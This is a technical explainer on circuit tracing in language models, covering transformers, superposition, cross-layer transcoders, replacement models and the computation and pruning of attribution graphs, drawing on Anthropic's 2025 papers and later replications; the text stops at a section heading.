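# Circuit tracing and the evidence that language models plan and reason in shared concepts before producing words

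## What is claimed, and how a language model computes its next word

Circuit tracing is a family of methods for following the computation inside a large language model, from the prompt it receives to the next word it produces. A large language model is a neural network that learns to continue text from a great many examples. Nobody writes its internal procedures by hand, so researchers have to work out how it reached an answer by working backwards from the billions of computations behind each word. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published the method in two companion papers on 27 March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) set out the technique, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight production model.

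*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic's announcement for general readers, states the results most plainly. Anthropic wrote that Claude "sometimes thinks in a conceptual space that is shared between languages" and that it can "plan what it will say many words ahead" and then write towards that destination. When a user asks for the capital of the state where Dallas is, Claude combines two facts (Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin) rather than merely reciting a stored answer. The planning result surprised the team, who had set out to show that the model did not plan.

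Anthropic acknowledges that even on short prompts the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, and that some of what it shows may be an artefact of the tools. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe their published cases as "existence proofs" and say the sample is undoubtedly biased. Such cases can establish that a mechanism operates on some prompts in one model, but not how often it does.

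### Three separate claims

The idea that a language model thinks before it speaks combines three claims, and any of them could be true while the others were false.

One claim is that models reason through intermediate steps. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model might have memorised the whole sentence, or it might first work out Texas and then look up the capital. Lindsey and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Haiku does work out Texas, and does so "in its head". This means during the forward pass, which is one run through all the network's layers to predict the next token. The phrase excludes chain of thought, where a model writes its steps out as text and can read them back. The researchers also found shortcut reasoning alongside the two-step route on the same prompt. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, a group from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and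 Google DeepMind, later found the same mixture in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, with one path through Texas and others straight from Dallas to Austin. So a model may both reason and remember when completing a single sentence.

The planning claim is that the model represents a particular word internally several tokens before writing it, as Claude 3.5 Haiku appeared to do with the rhyme word of a couplet. In the weaker form, forward planning, this early representation causes the model to write the word when it reaches the word's position. In the stronger form, backward planning, the representation also causes the model to choose intervening words that lead up to the planned one. A model could plan forward without planning backward if it represented the rhyme word early but chose the rest of the line without regard to it.

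Another claim is that some of the model's concepts are shared across languages. The evidence is that the same internal units are active, and play the same role, when the model gives the opposite of "small" in English, French or Chinese.

A model could infer Texas as an intermediate step towards answering "Austin" without planning any word in advance. It could also use the same concept of smallness in three languages and still choose each word only when producing it. Planning doesn't require concepts shared across languages either, since a model that knew only French could plan its rhymes.

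### From tokens to output scores

The transformer is the standard design for large language models, and Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give the textbook account of its parts. A transformer reads and writes tokens: words, parts of words or punctuation marks. GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 of them. In the version that the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020) examined in *interpreting GPT*, each token becomes a vector of 1,600 numbers, which then passes through 48 blocks. Every block has an attention layer followed by an MLP layer. (Researchers often call a whole block a "layer" when they count depth.)

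The vector at each token position is the residual stream. Layers never overwrite it. Each one reads from it and adds its result:

x′ = x + Attention(x)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

In most models, a rescaling step called layer normalisation comes before each of the two. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out that, because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, the stream at any depth is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. The stream carries information from earlier layers to later ones but does no processing itself.

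An MLP works within one position. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get the activations of a large set of neurons, passes these through a nonlinear function (the classic one sets negative values to zero), and multiplies the result by a second matrix to get a vector of the original size.

Attention moves information between positions. For the token at position i, an attention head computes a weight α_ij for every position j up to and including i, by comparing the vectors at the two positions. A function called softmax makes the weights positive and makes them add up to one. The head then adds this to the stream at position i:

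W_O · (the sum of α_ij · W_V · x_j over all j ≤ i)

The matrix W_V determines what the head takes from each position, and W_O determines how it writes the result. The head therefore computes where to read from separately from what it carries over.

After the last block, an unembedding matrix, W_U, converts the final vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The software picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs the network again.

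### Two senses of "before"

The computation forms a grid, with a column for each token and a row for each layer. One step can come before another by being in a lower layer of the same forward pass or at an earlier position in the text.

The Dallas result concerns depth. The network arrives at Texas in lower layers than Austin, and it writes no word between the two. The language claim is also mostly about depth, since the shared concepts are chiefly in the middle layers. The planning claim concerns position in the text. Evidence of a plan requires "rabbit" to appear in an earlier column, while the model is still writing other words. Finding "rabbit" in a middle layer during the pass that outputs "rabbit" is not evidence of a plan, because a network with many layers may well arrive at its answer before the top layer.

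A language model emits one token at a time, but attention lets it carry a plan for a later word forward before that word appears in the text. As Jurafsky and Martin explain, the computation for a token at layer k+1 draws on the layer-k vectors of every earlier token, and these vectors contain whatever the network has worked out at those positions. The earlier vectors do not change as the text grows, because no position can read from a later one. A representation of "rabbit" at the end of one line therefore remains available to every token of the next. Lindsey and colleagues had first expected to find improvisation rather than planning.

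Information passes between positions only from lower layers to higher ones, so later positions can use something first computed at layer 30 only from layer 31 on. The top layer's output reaches later positions only through the token that the software picks. The design therefore permits an unwritten plan if the network forms it in an early enough layer. Only experiments can show whether a trained model forms such plans.

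### Superposition, and why researchers look for features

A single neuron in a language model usually doesn't correspond to one concept, such as Texas, because neurons tend to be polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated things.

The leading explanation is superposition, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Suppose each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. If concepts 1, 2 and so on have directions W_1, W_2, … and are present with strengths x_1, x_2, …, the network's state is the sum

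x_1·W_1 + x_2·W_2 + …

A space of m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to one another, but for many more that are nearly at right angles. A network that uses these extra directions can represent more concepts than it has neurons, but when one concept is active, others look slightly active too. This interference does little harm if concepts are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because two of them are then seldom active at once.

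To check that networks do this, the team trained very small ones to compress 20 artificial features into 5 dimensions and then recover them. A purely linear network kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. So did a network with a nonlinear output, as long as the features were always active. When the features were sparse, meaning each was active only some of the time, the nonlinear network began to store extra ones, at first in pairs that pointed in exactly opposite directions. The researchers said it was very unclear how much of what they found in these toy networks would apply to real ones.

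If the explanation holds, researchers need to find the directions. Circuit tracing searches for them with transcoders, auxiliary networks that learn to reproduce an MLP's output through sparsely active units called features. Each feature is active on few inputs and often corresponds to a concept that a person can name. A person chooses the name after reading texts on which the feature is active, so "the Texas feature" is shorthand for someone's interpretation of those texts. Lindsey and colleagues concede that the notion of a feature "remains fuzzy".

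### The logit lens

There is a much simpler way to look at a middle layer, and it needs no extra training. In the 2020 post, nostalgebraist took the step that GPT-2 applies to its final vector and applied it early. If h_l is the residual stream after layer l, and LN is the final layer normalisation, the logit lens is

p_l = softmax(W_U · LN(h_l))

At the last layer, this is the model's actual prediction. At any earlier layer, it is the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing.

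The results on GPT-2 made surprising sense. The lowest layers often gave nonsense, but higher layers gave words of the right general type and then better guesses, which the last layers refined. After "GPT-3, an", the early candidates included "enormous" and "massive". Some answers appeared much later. In a passage that repeats the phrase "when people say plasma", the second "plasma" emerged only in the last few layers, even though the pattern to copy was already in the text.

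The lens works because every layer adds to the same vector, which makes the network more likely to keep one format throughout. But it doesn't have to. As nostalgebraist noted, a network could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute exactly the same outputs, while the lens would produce gibberish. Something similar does seem to happen in real models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens fails to give plausible predictions for two other families of models, BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and that even where it seems to work, a feature's representation may drift between layers. So when the lens doesn't show a concept, that is only weak evidence that the concept is absent.

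A positive result from the lens also needs careful interpretation. The lens can return only items from the vocabulary, so a concept that belonged to no language would still appear as a word in some language. The lens is also built around the next token, so it may miss a word that the model holds for use eight tokens later, because that word need not be represented like an imminent prediction.

### Finding information and showing that the model uses it

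A researcher who reads "Texas" out of a middle layer has shown that the information is there, but not that the model used it to produce "Austin."

Slides from CS221M, a course that covers probing and steering language models, illustrate this with a classroom example. The number of assignments a student hands in predicts whether the student will pass the final. But collecting more assignments may not help more students pass, if the number predicts success only because diligent students both hand in their work and study for the exam.

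The same goes for a probe, a small classifier that a researcher trains to detect some property in a model's activations. A successful probe shows that the property can be recovered from the activations, but the model may not use it. Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, cautions in its teaching material that a probe's results may not reflect how the model performs its original task. This is a serious concern when testing for planning, because after a line that ends in "grab it", a probe might predict "rabbit" from the sound of that line, whether or not the model had already chosen a word.

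Causal evidence requires changing the model's internal state while keeping the prompt the same, then observing the output. In the Dallas case, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features they had labelled "Texas" and activated California features found on a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". This is much stronger evidence than finding the "Texas" features active, because the answer would have stayed "Austin" if the model had not been using them.

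Interventions also provide limited evidence. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues argue that causal interpretations in this field often go beyond the evidence, and that an intervention supports a claim about how that particular edit affects a measured behaviour. The Sacramento result shows that changing the Texas features can change the answer on this prompt. The swap alone does not show how much of the original answer, "Austin", came through those features and how much came through the shortcut from Dallas.

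## Building a replacement model with readable parts

Tracing a path from "Dallas" to "Austin" requires a list of parts for the path to run through, which transcoder features supply. Researchers train transcoders to imitate the model's MLPs, then replace the MLPs with them. They trace paths through the result, called a replacement model. Every later finding therefore depends on how well the replacement model copies the original and whether it reaches its outputs in the same way.

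### Copying what an MLP does

Researchers already used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find features. An SAE takes the vector at one point in the model, turns it into a small number of active features, and rebuilds the same vector from them. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda introduced the transcoder as a tool for circuit analysis in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024). A transcoder has much the same design as an SAE, but it takes the vector that goes into an MLP and predicts the vector that comes out.

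An SAE may be enough to find which concepts are present, but tracing also requires knowing how an early feature affects a later one. With SAEs, there is still an MLP between the two. A change in the early feature passes through thousands of nonlinear neurons, so its effect depends on whatever else is active. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) names this as a weakness of SAEs, which compress activations and don't model what a component does.

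A transcoder's features replace the MLP's computation. If a researcher also fixes the attention weights and layer normalisation at their values on one prompt, only addition and multiplication by fixed numbers remain between one feature's output and the next feature's input. Doubling a feature's activation therefore doubles its direct contribution to the next feature. The only nonlinearity left is the threshold above which each feature becomes active. Ameisen and colleagues chose transcoders over SAEs because of this linearity between features.

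### The equations of a cross-layer transcoder

They settled on the cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the output of that layer's MLP and of every later MLP.

Let x_ℓ be the residual stream at layer ℓ for one token position. The activations of that layer's features are

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ · x_ℓ)

The encoder matrix W_enc,ℓ has one row for each feature, and multiplying it by x_ℓ measures how strongly x_ℓ points in each feature's direction. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves larger ones unchanged, so most entries of a_ℓ are zero.

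The CLT then estimates the output of the MLP at layer ℓ:

ŷ_ℓ = W_dec,1→ℓ · a_1 + W_dec,2→ℓ · a_2 + … + W_dec,ℓ→ℓ · a_ℓ

Each decoder matrix W_dec,k→ℓ turns the active features of layer k into a contribution to layer ℓ. In a model with ten MLPs, a feature at layer 3 has eight output vectors, one for each layer from 3 to 10.

Training adjusts these matrices to make the sum of two quantities as small as possible. One is the reconstruction loss, which compares the estimate with y_ℓ, the real MLP's output:

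L_MSE = the sum over all layers ℓ of ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖²

The bars stand for the length of a vector. The other quantity is a sparsity penalty:

L_sparsity = λ · the sum over all layers ℓ and features i of tanh(c · ‖W_dec,i,ℓ‖ · a_i,ℓ)

Here a_i,ℓ is the activation of feature i at layer ℓ, and W_dec,i,ℓ is all of that feature's output vectors joined end to end. The tanh function starts at 0 and levels off at 1, so an inactive feature adds no penalty and a strongly active one adds about λ. Researchers choose λ to set how much sparsity matters relative to accuracy, and c to set how quickly the penalty levels off. The formula includes the length of the output vectors because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the CLT's activations and enlarging its output vectors to match.

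The penalty favors using one feature to write to many layers. A single feature that writes to seven layers adds at most λ to the penalty, while seven features that each write to one layer can add up to 7λ.

Training the CLT doesn't change the original model. Researchers run the model on a large amount of text, record every MLP's inputs and outputs, and train the CLT on the recordings. Ameisen and colleagues used about 3 billion tokens to train their largest CLT for a small 18-layer research model, and about 16 billion for their largest on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

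### How close the copies come

The largest CLT for the 18-layer model has 10 million features, of which 88 are active at each token on average. Its normalised reconstruction error is about 11.5%, where 0% would be a perfect copy. The largest CLT for Haiku has 30 million features, of which 235 are active at each token on average, and its error is 21.7%. The best-known planning and language results come from Haiku, so they depend on the less accurate CLT.

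A harder test replaces all the MLPs with the CLT at once. Attention works as usual, but each layer receives slightly wrong input from the layers below. The CLT never saw such input in training, and its errors build up. With the 10-million-feature CLT installed, the 18-layer model's most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of prompts.

Ameisen and colleagues measured that 50% on randomly sampled prompts, keeping only those where the original model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. They did this to exclude "boring" tokens, such as the second half of a familiar phrase. The filter probably makes the test harder, since near-certain tokens should be the easiest to match, and agreement on ordinary text may well be higher.

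Still, the replacement model disagrees with the original half the time on these prompts, so it can't fully explain what the original does. For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore add back whatever the CLT's reconstructions missed. These additions, shown in the graph as error nodes, make the output match exactly but don't explain any of the model's computation.

### Cross-layer or per-layer?

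The simpler option is to train an ordinary transcoder for each MLP separately. These per-layer transcoders need far fewer decoder matrices, and researchers can train them one at a time. But a concept that persists through many layers tends to appear as a new feature in each one.

Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the difference with example graphs from the 18-layer model. For an analogy about capital cities, the average path length from the prompt to the output was 2.3 with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. They also compared replacement scores, which measure the share of influence on the output that the graph traces back to the prompt rather than to errors. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", the score was 0.61 with a CLT and 0.37 with per-layer transcoders. Averages over a larger set of prompts also favoured CLTs. The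 researchers report that with equal training compute, CLTs did better on some measures and about equally well on others.

In the replication by five organisations, Lindsey and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) and per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 with roughly equal numbers of parameters, so the CLTs had a quarter as many features per layer. The CLTs still generally performed better, though the per-layer transcoders were not dramatically worse.

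The group also looked for a way to get the same benefit with less computation. A skip transcoder is a per-layer transcoder with an extra linear connection from the MLP's input to its output. On GPT-2 it reduced the reconstruction error but didn't improve the replacement score, although it helped somewhat on Llama 3.2 1B. The researchers also trained a skip transcoder further to match the original model's predictions. KL divergence, which measures the gap between the two sets of predictions, fell from 0.33 to 0.20. But the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705, so the copy became slightly worse for tracing even though it predicted the model's output better.

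### When short paths leave out real steps

The prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" illustrates both the benefit and the possible drawback of a CLT's shorter paths. With per-layer transcoders, Ameisen and colleagues found a path of length seven consisting only of Copenhagen features. The CLT replaced them all with features at layer 1.

This is often what a researcher wants. In many models the vectors in the residual stream grow from layer to layer, so information from early layers would make up a shrinking share of them unless the model kept amplifying it. Seven Copenhagen features in a row may be seven rounds of amplification, and reading each one separately teaches little. A long chain is also fragile, because the trace stops at any layer whose transcoder lacks the right feature.

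The per-layer graph also showed the Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, which started a chain in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced one another. None of this back-and-forth appeared in the CLT's graph. A CLT feature at layer 1 has its own output vector for every later layer, so it can supply directly what the original model might have computed in several steps. Ameisen and colleagues accept that if the original model contains the chain, the CLT is mechanistically unfaithful here, meaning it gets its results by a different mechanism. The per-layer transcoders are also approximations, so their graph doesn't establish whether the original model contains the chain.

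*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines a toy model that computes true-or-false functions in a known way. CLTs could rewrite a computation with several successive steps as a sum of one-step computations, which gave the same output but misrepresented how the model produced it. A LessWrong post under the same title, written after a one-week research sprint, adds that common sparsity penalties can encourage this. That fits the penalty described above, which is smaller for one feature writing to many layers than for a chain of features. The post also reports preliminary evidence from real language models, in which the two kinds of transcoder sometimes implied sharply different explanations of the same behaviour.

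In the Dallas example, the CLT's bias towards fewer steps doesn't readily explain why Texas shows up as an intermediate step in Haiku. But it could explain part of the apparent shortcut from Dallas straight to Austin, because a direct connection in a CLT's graph may stand for a route that passes through Texas in the original model.

### Using the model's own neurons

It may be possible to skip the training and use raw neurons. Ameisen and colleagues tried this, setting neurons below an activation threshold to zero, and found them clearly worse than either kind of transcoder. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, object that this was a weak baseline. Ameisen's team had not reported results for replacing CLT features with neurons in the same tracing procedure.

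Earlier work on neurons often used the MLP's final output as the neuron baseline. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations inside the MLP, just after the nonlinear function and before the second matrix. The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which may make concepts more likely to line up with individual neurons. Circuits built from these activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from MLP outputs. The team also adopted RelP, a better way of scoring how much each neuron matters. RelP replaces the model's nonlinear operations with linear approximations for the given prompt, then multiplies each neuron's activation by the output's sensitivity to that neuron.

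They tested this on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should give "does" a higher probability than "do". The researchers kept the highest-scoring neurons, set all the others to their average activation, and measured how much of the gap between the two words remained. Keeping about 200 neurons preserved nearly all of the gap, and removing them eliminated nearly all of it. Neurons did as well as SAE features in this experiment, which didn't include a CLT.

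The team then studied the Dallas question in the instruction-tuned version of the same model. Automatic tracing found 257 important neurons, from which the researchers picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". When they suppressed the Texas group, the model still named a state capital, but for another state. A single neuron at layer 23 could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions. These results are useful support for the two-step account because they come from a different model and don't depend on a trained copy. But people still had to do much of the interpretation, including choosing which neurons to group. Arora and colleagues say that even a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

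In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and found that many features were near-copies of single neurons. They define these "neuron features" as features whose input and output directions both closely match those of the same neuron. Neuron features are a minority of all features, but they account for roughly half of all feature activations in late layers.

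Neuron features also seem to be the most dependable. A feature that disappears when the transcoder is retrained is a weak basis for a claim about the model. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting point and looked for features that appeared in both. Under most training settings, more than half of the recurring features were neuron features. A transcoder with a million features had only about 22,000 that recurred, close to the 20,480 that the layer's neurons provide if positive and negative activations count separately.

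Transcoders did better than neurons on two measures. When Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons and added a trained linear correction, the predictions stayed closer to the original model's than they did with a transcoder, but the reconstruction of the MLP outputs was worse. Transcoders were also far better at finding narrow concepts. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers picked the best-matching transcoder feature and the best-matching neuron, then checked whether the text that most activated each one contained the phrase. It did for 75.6% of the phrases with transcoder features and for almost none with neurons. But the researchers are unsure how far the original model represents such features.

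Most of these results concern per-layer transcoders, but the two researchers also made a preliminary check of two open CLTs. The more a feature relied on writing to later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron. They think this hints that the cross-layer connections don't reflect the original computation. Two small models are weak evidence, but the finding agrees with the toy-model result.

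### Tools, open models and costs

Outside researchers can now do most of this themselves on open models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) announced circuit-tracer, a free library built by two participants in the company's fellowship programme. Its interface on the website Neuronpedia lets anyone generate and explore graphs without installing anything. Users can also change features of Gemma-2 2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, on the site and see how the output changes. The library can run this model on the free graphics processors in Google's Colab service.

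PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page, which describes a version published from a fork of the original code, lists these ready-made transcoders:

| Model | Per-layer | Cross-layer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | Yes | Yes, in two sizes |
| Llama-3.2 1B | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen-3, 0.6B to 14B | Yes | Not listed |
| Gemma-3, 270M to 27B | Yes | Not listed |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Not listed | Yes |

The list is not exhaustive. Singhal and Kumar's *Believe it or Not* used ready-made CLTs from the Gemma Scope 2 collection on Gemma 3 1B. Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.2 1B are convenient for testing claims about intermediate steps because both per-layer transcoders and CLTs exist for them. If a step appears in the per-layer graph but not in the CLT graph, the CLT may have skipped over it.

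Training a new CLT takes much more compute than using an existing one. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take roughly 210 hours on one H100, a high-end Nvidia data-centre processor. They estimate 3,844 hours for the 9-billion-parameter version, with 5 million features and three times as much training text. Training takes this long partly because the number of decoder matrices grows with the square of the number of layers.

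In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) present an open library for this kind of training. They used it to train a CLT with 65,536 features in each of Llama-3.2 1B's 16 layers, about a million in all, on 300 million tokens. This took 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 processor-hours. The recorded activations would have filled about 20 terabytes. Compression cut that to about 4 terabytes but made the recordings less precise.

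Draye and colleagues report that their CLTs for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2 1B reach replacement scores of about 0.8 and explain 70 to 80% of the variation in MLP outputs. They also tried training directly for a high replacement score, but the results were unstable, so they still train for accurate reconstruction as a proxy for that score.

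## Computing, pruning and reading an attribution graph

An attribution graph traces how a model arrived at one output token on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues introduce the procedure with an invented organisation. They gave their 18-layer model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it finished the acronym with "DAG", a single token in its vocabulary. Because the organisation doesn't exist, the model is unlikely to have memorised its acronym. It presumably worked out the letters from the words, and the graph should show how it did so.

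### The local replacement model

To cancel the replacement model's errors on a single prompt, the researchers construct a local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention weights, the scaling factors of its layer normalisation, and the output of every MLP. The attention weights and scaling factors then stay fixed at their recorded values. Transcoder features replace the MLPs as before, and at each layer and token position an error term makes up the difference:

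error = recorded MLP output − the features' reconstruction of it

All the activations and outputs now match the original exactly because the error terms make up any difference, so they would match even if the transcoder were useless. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a curve at one point but diverges from it elsewhere.

Each error term becomes an error node in the graph. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a trace that reaches one stops there. The researchers still found interesting paths on most of their published prompts. They failed on a prompt with scrambled spelling and capitals that requested malicious software. The model refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had activated the refusal features. The CLT probably works poorly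 on text so unlike its training data.

Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph shows what information moved from one position to another, but not why the model moved it.

### Computing the edges

The nodes of the graph are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the candidate output tokens. A feature that is active at two positions gets two nodes. The edge from a source feature s to a target t is

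edge(s→t) = a_s · w_st

Here a_s is the source's activation on this prompt, and w_st is the linear weight from source to target, which is how much the target's input rises per unit of the source's activation. Tokens and error nodes have no activation, so the calculation uses their vectors unchanged.

To find w_st, start with what the source feature writes. It adds an output vector d_ℓ to the residual stream at its own layer ℓ_s and at later ones. The target reads the stream at layer ℓ_t with its encoder vector e_t, which is its row of the encoder matrix. In between, a vector can stay where it is in the stream, or an attention head can carry it to a later position, multiplying it by the head's recorded attention weight and by the matrices W_V and W_O. These are all multiplications by fixed numbers. If the matrix J_ℓ adds up every such route from the source's position to the target's, then

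w_st = the sum of d_ℓ · J_ℓ · e_t over all layers ℓ from ℓ_s to ℓ_t − 1

A backward pass adds up all the routes, which are too many to list one by one. Developers normally use backward passes in training, to calculate how a small change in each internal value would affect the model's error. For an attribution graph, the researcher starts the pass at the target's encoder vector and blocks it at the MLP outputs, the attention weights and the normalisation factors, which leaves only the linear routes. The pass produces a vector for every earlier layer and position. The dot product of that vector and the source's output there gives the edge's weight.

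Blocking the MLP outputs also prevents double counting. If a source affects the target through another feature, the graph already shows that effect as a path of two edges.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that each backward pass yields all the edges into one target. Repeating the pass for every target completes the graph, so the computation required grows with the number of active features. To reduce it, Ameisen and colleagues sometimes start at the output and work backwards, always processing the node with the most influence so far.

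### Why incoming edges sum to the pre-activation

A feature's pre-activation is its value before the threshold. For target t, it is the encoder vector multiplied by the (normalised) residual stream:

h_t = e_t · x

In the local replacement model, x is the sum of what all the earlier nodes have contributed at that point. Call these contributions x_1, x_2 and so on. Then

h_t = e_t · x_1 + e_t · x_2 + …

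Each term on the right is one incoming edge. The error nodes cover whatever the features missed, so together they account for all of the MLP outputs. Ameisen's CLTs also have no bias terms, which would add a constant to h_t that belonged to no node. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) follows this choice. If h_t is above the threshold, the feature's activation equals h_t, so the edges sum to that activation.

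### From edges to influence

Suppose a small graph has two input tokens (A and B), one feature, one error node and one output. The feature receives 3 from A and 1 from the error node, so its pre-activation is 4. The output receives 4 from the feature, 3 from B and 1 directly from A.

A's direct edge is the weakest of the three into the output, but A also supplies most of what the feature passes on. To take both routes into account, divide each edge by the total entering its target:

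| Target | From A | From B | From the error node | From the feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | – |
| Output | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.5 |

The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. A reaches the output directly with strength 0.125 and through the feature with strength 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375, so its influence is 0.5. B's influence is 0.375. The error node acts only through the feature, so its influence is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. These three add up to 1, because everything that enters the output starts at one of them. The feature also has an influence of 0.5, but all of it comes from A and the error node.

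A real graph needs matrices. Let N be the table of shares, with a row for each target and a column for each source. Multiplying N by itself gives the strengths of all two-step paths, N³ gives the three-step paths, and so on. The total influence of every node on every other is

T = N + N² + N³ + … = (I − N)^−1 − I

where I is the identity matrix. (Ameisen and colleagues call these matrices A and B.) The series comes to an end because edges never lead back to earlier nodes. In the example, the entry for A's effect on the output is 0.125 in N and 0.375 in N², and N³ is zero. If the graph has several candidate outputs, the researchers average their rows of T, weighted by the probability of each token.

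The shares use absolute values, so an edge that suppresses its target counts as much as one that promotes it. In Ameisen's graph for "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", basketball features raise the score of "basketball" and lower that of "football". Influence shows that these features matter to both words, but a reader has to check the signed edges to see whether they raise or lower each word's score.

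### Replacement and completeness

Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of features rather than errors. One of them, the replacement score, is the share of influence on the output that starts at prompt tokens rather than error nodes. In the example, it is 0.5 + 0.375 = 0.875.

The completeness score is a weighted average, across nodes, of the share of each node's direct input that doesn't come from error nodes. Nodes with more influence on the output get more weight. In the example, the output node has a weight of 1 and gets none of its direct input from the error node. The feature has a weight of 0.5 and gets 75% of its input from A. Completeness is therefore (1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.75) / 1.5, or about 0.92.

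The gap between the scores widens as paths get longer. If every node in a chain gets 20% of its input from errors, completeness stays at 0.80 however long the chain is, while replacement falls to 0.64 after two steps and 0.51 after three. This probably explains much of the CLTs' advantage on the prompt about examiner interviews, where their replacement score was far higher than that of per-layer transcoders but completeness was nearly equal, at 0.80 and 0.78. The per-layer transcoders seem to have done about as well at each step, but their paths had more steps where errors could enter.

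The errors are also uneven across layers. Zhuo and colleagues trained a CLT on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open 36-layer model, with ten active features per token at every layer. It left about 5 to 12% of the variation in MLP outputs unexplained in the first few layers, but over 40% in layers 15 to 19. They then kept the total number of active features the same but let training divide it among the layers. The middle layers got more features, the overall error fell slightly, and graphs built from the new CLT had higher replacement and completeness scores. If other models are similar, graphs are least complete in the middle layers, where researchers look for concepts shared between languages.

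### Pruning

About a hundred features are active at each position, and even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Researchers therefore prune the graph before reading it.

Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes by their influence on the output and keep the top nodes that together account for 80% of the total. They then recompute influence in the smaller graph. They score each remaining edge by multiplying its share of the target node's input by the target's influence, and keep the top edges that together account for 98% of the total score. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and about one edge in 500. The researchers picked both thresholds by hand and describe the choice as arbitrary.

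When they score a pruned graph, they count the removed nodes as errors, so the loss is visible. They published this comparison for another acronym prompt:

| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Moving from 0.95 to the default removes over three quarters of the nodes and lowers completeness by 0.17. That is a reasonable trade for someone who has to read the result, though the removed nodes may well include a mechanism that contributes only a little to the output.

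Pruning thresholds mean different things in different set-ups, so a smaller published graph is not evidence that the model did something simpler. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used a node threshold of 0.7 on Gemma-2-2B with per-layer transcoders and still had about 585 nodes per graph, compared with 27 in the table. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) keeps 80% of node influence, as Ameisen's team does, but 95% of edge influence, and only after limiting the graph to the 4,096 most influential features.

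### Labelling the features behind "DAG"

A typical pruned graph still has hundreds of nodes, each identified only by a number. To label a node, a researcher reads the texts on which its feature is most active, checks which output tokens the feature promotes, and looks at the node's neighbours in the graph.

Features near the two ends of the network are the easiest to label. Many in the early layers respond to a particular word, such as "digital". Many in the late layers promote a particular output, and researchers label these "say X". Features in between are more abstract and harder to label. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from a language model's proposed label, but generally found human labels more reliable.

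The next step is to group features into supernodes. In the acronym graph, three features are active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different capitalisation and contexts. Those differences don't matter here because the acronym depends only on the word starting with D, and all three features promote the same later nodes. The researchers therefore treat them as one supernode. Its edges to other supernodes are weighted averages of the edges between their member features.

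With the features grouped, the graph has three main paths. "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each activate features that promote the word's first letter in the right place, with D first, A second and G third. Attention carries this information from the words to the position where the model has to answer. The letter features then feed others, including a group for "say DA", and finally a group for "say DAG", which promotes the output token. Each group also has a direct edge to the output. Other features represent that the text is inside an acronym and that the acronym already has its N.

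"National" has hardly any influence in this graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect it acts mainly by affecting where the model attends, which a graph with fixed attention can't show.

### Where judgement enters

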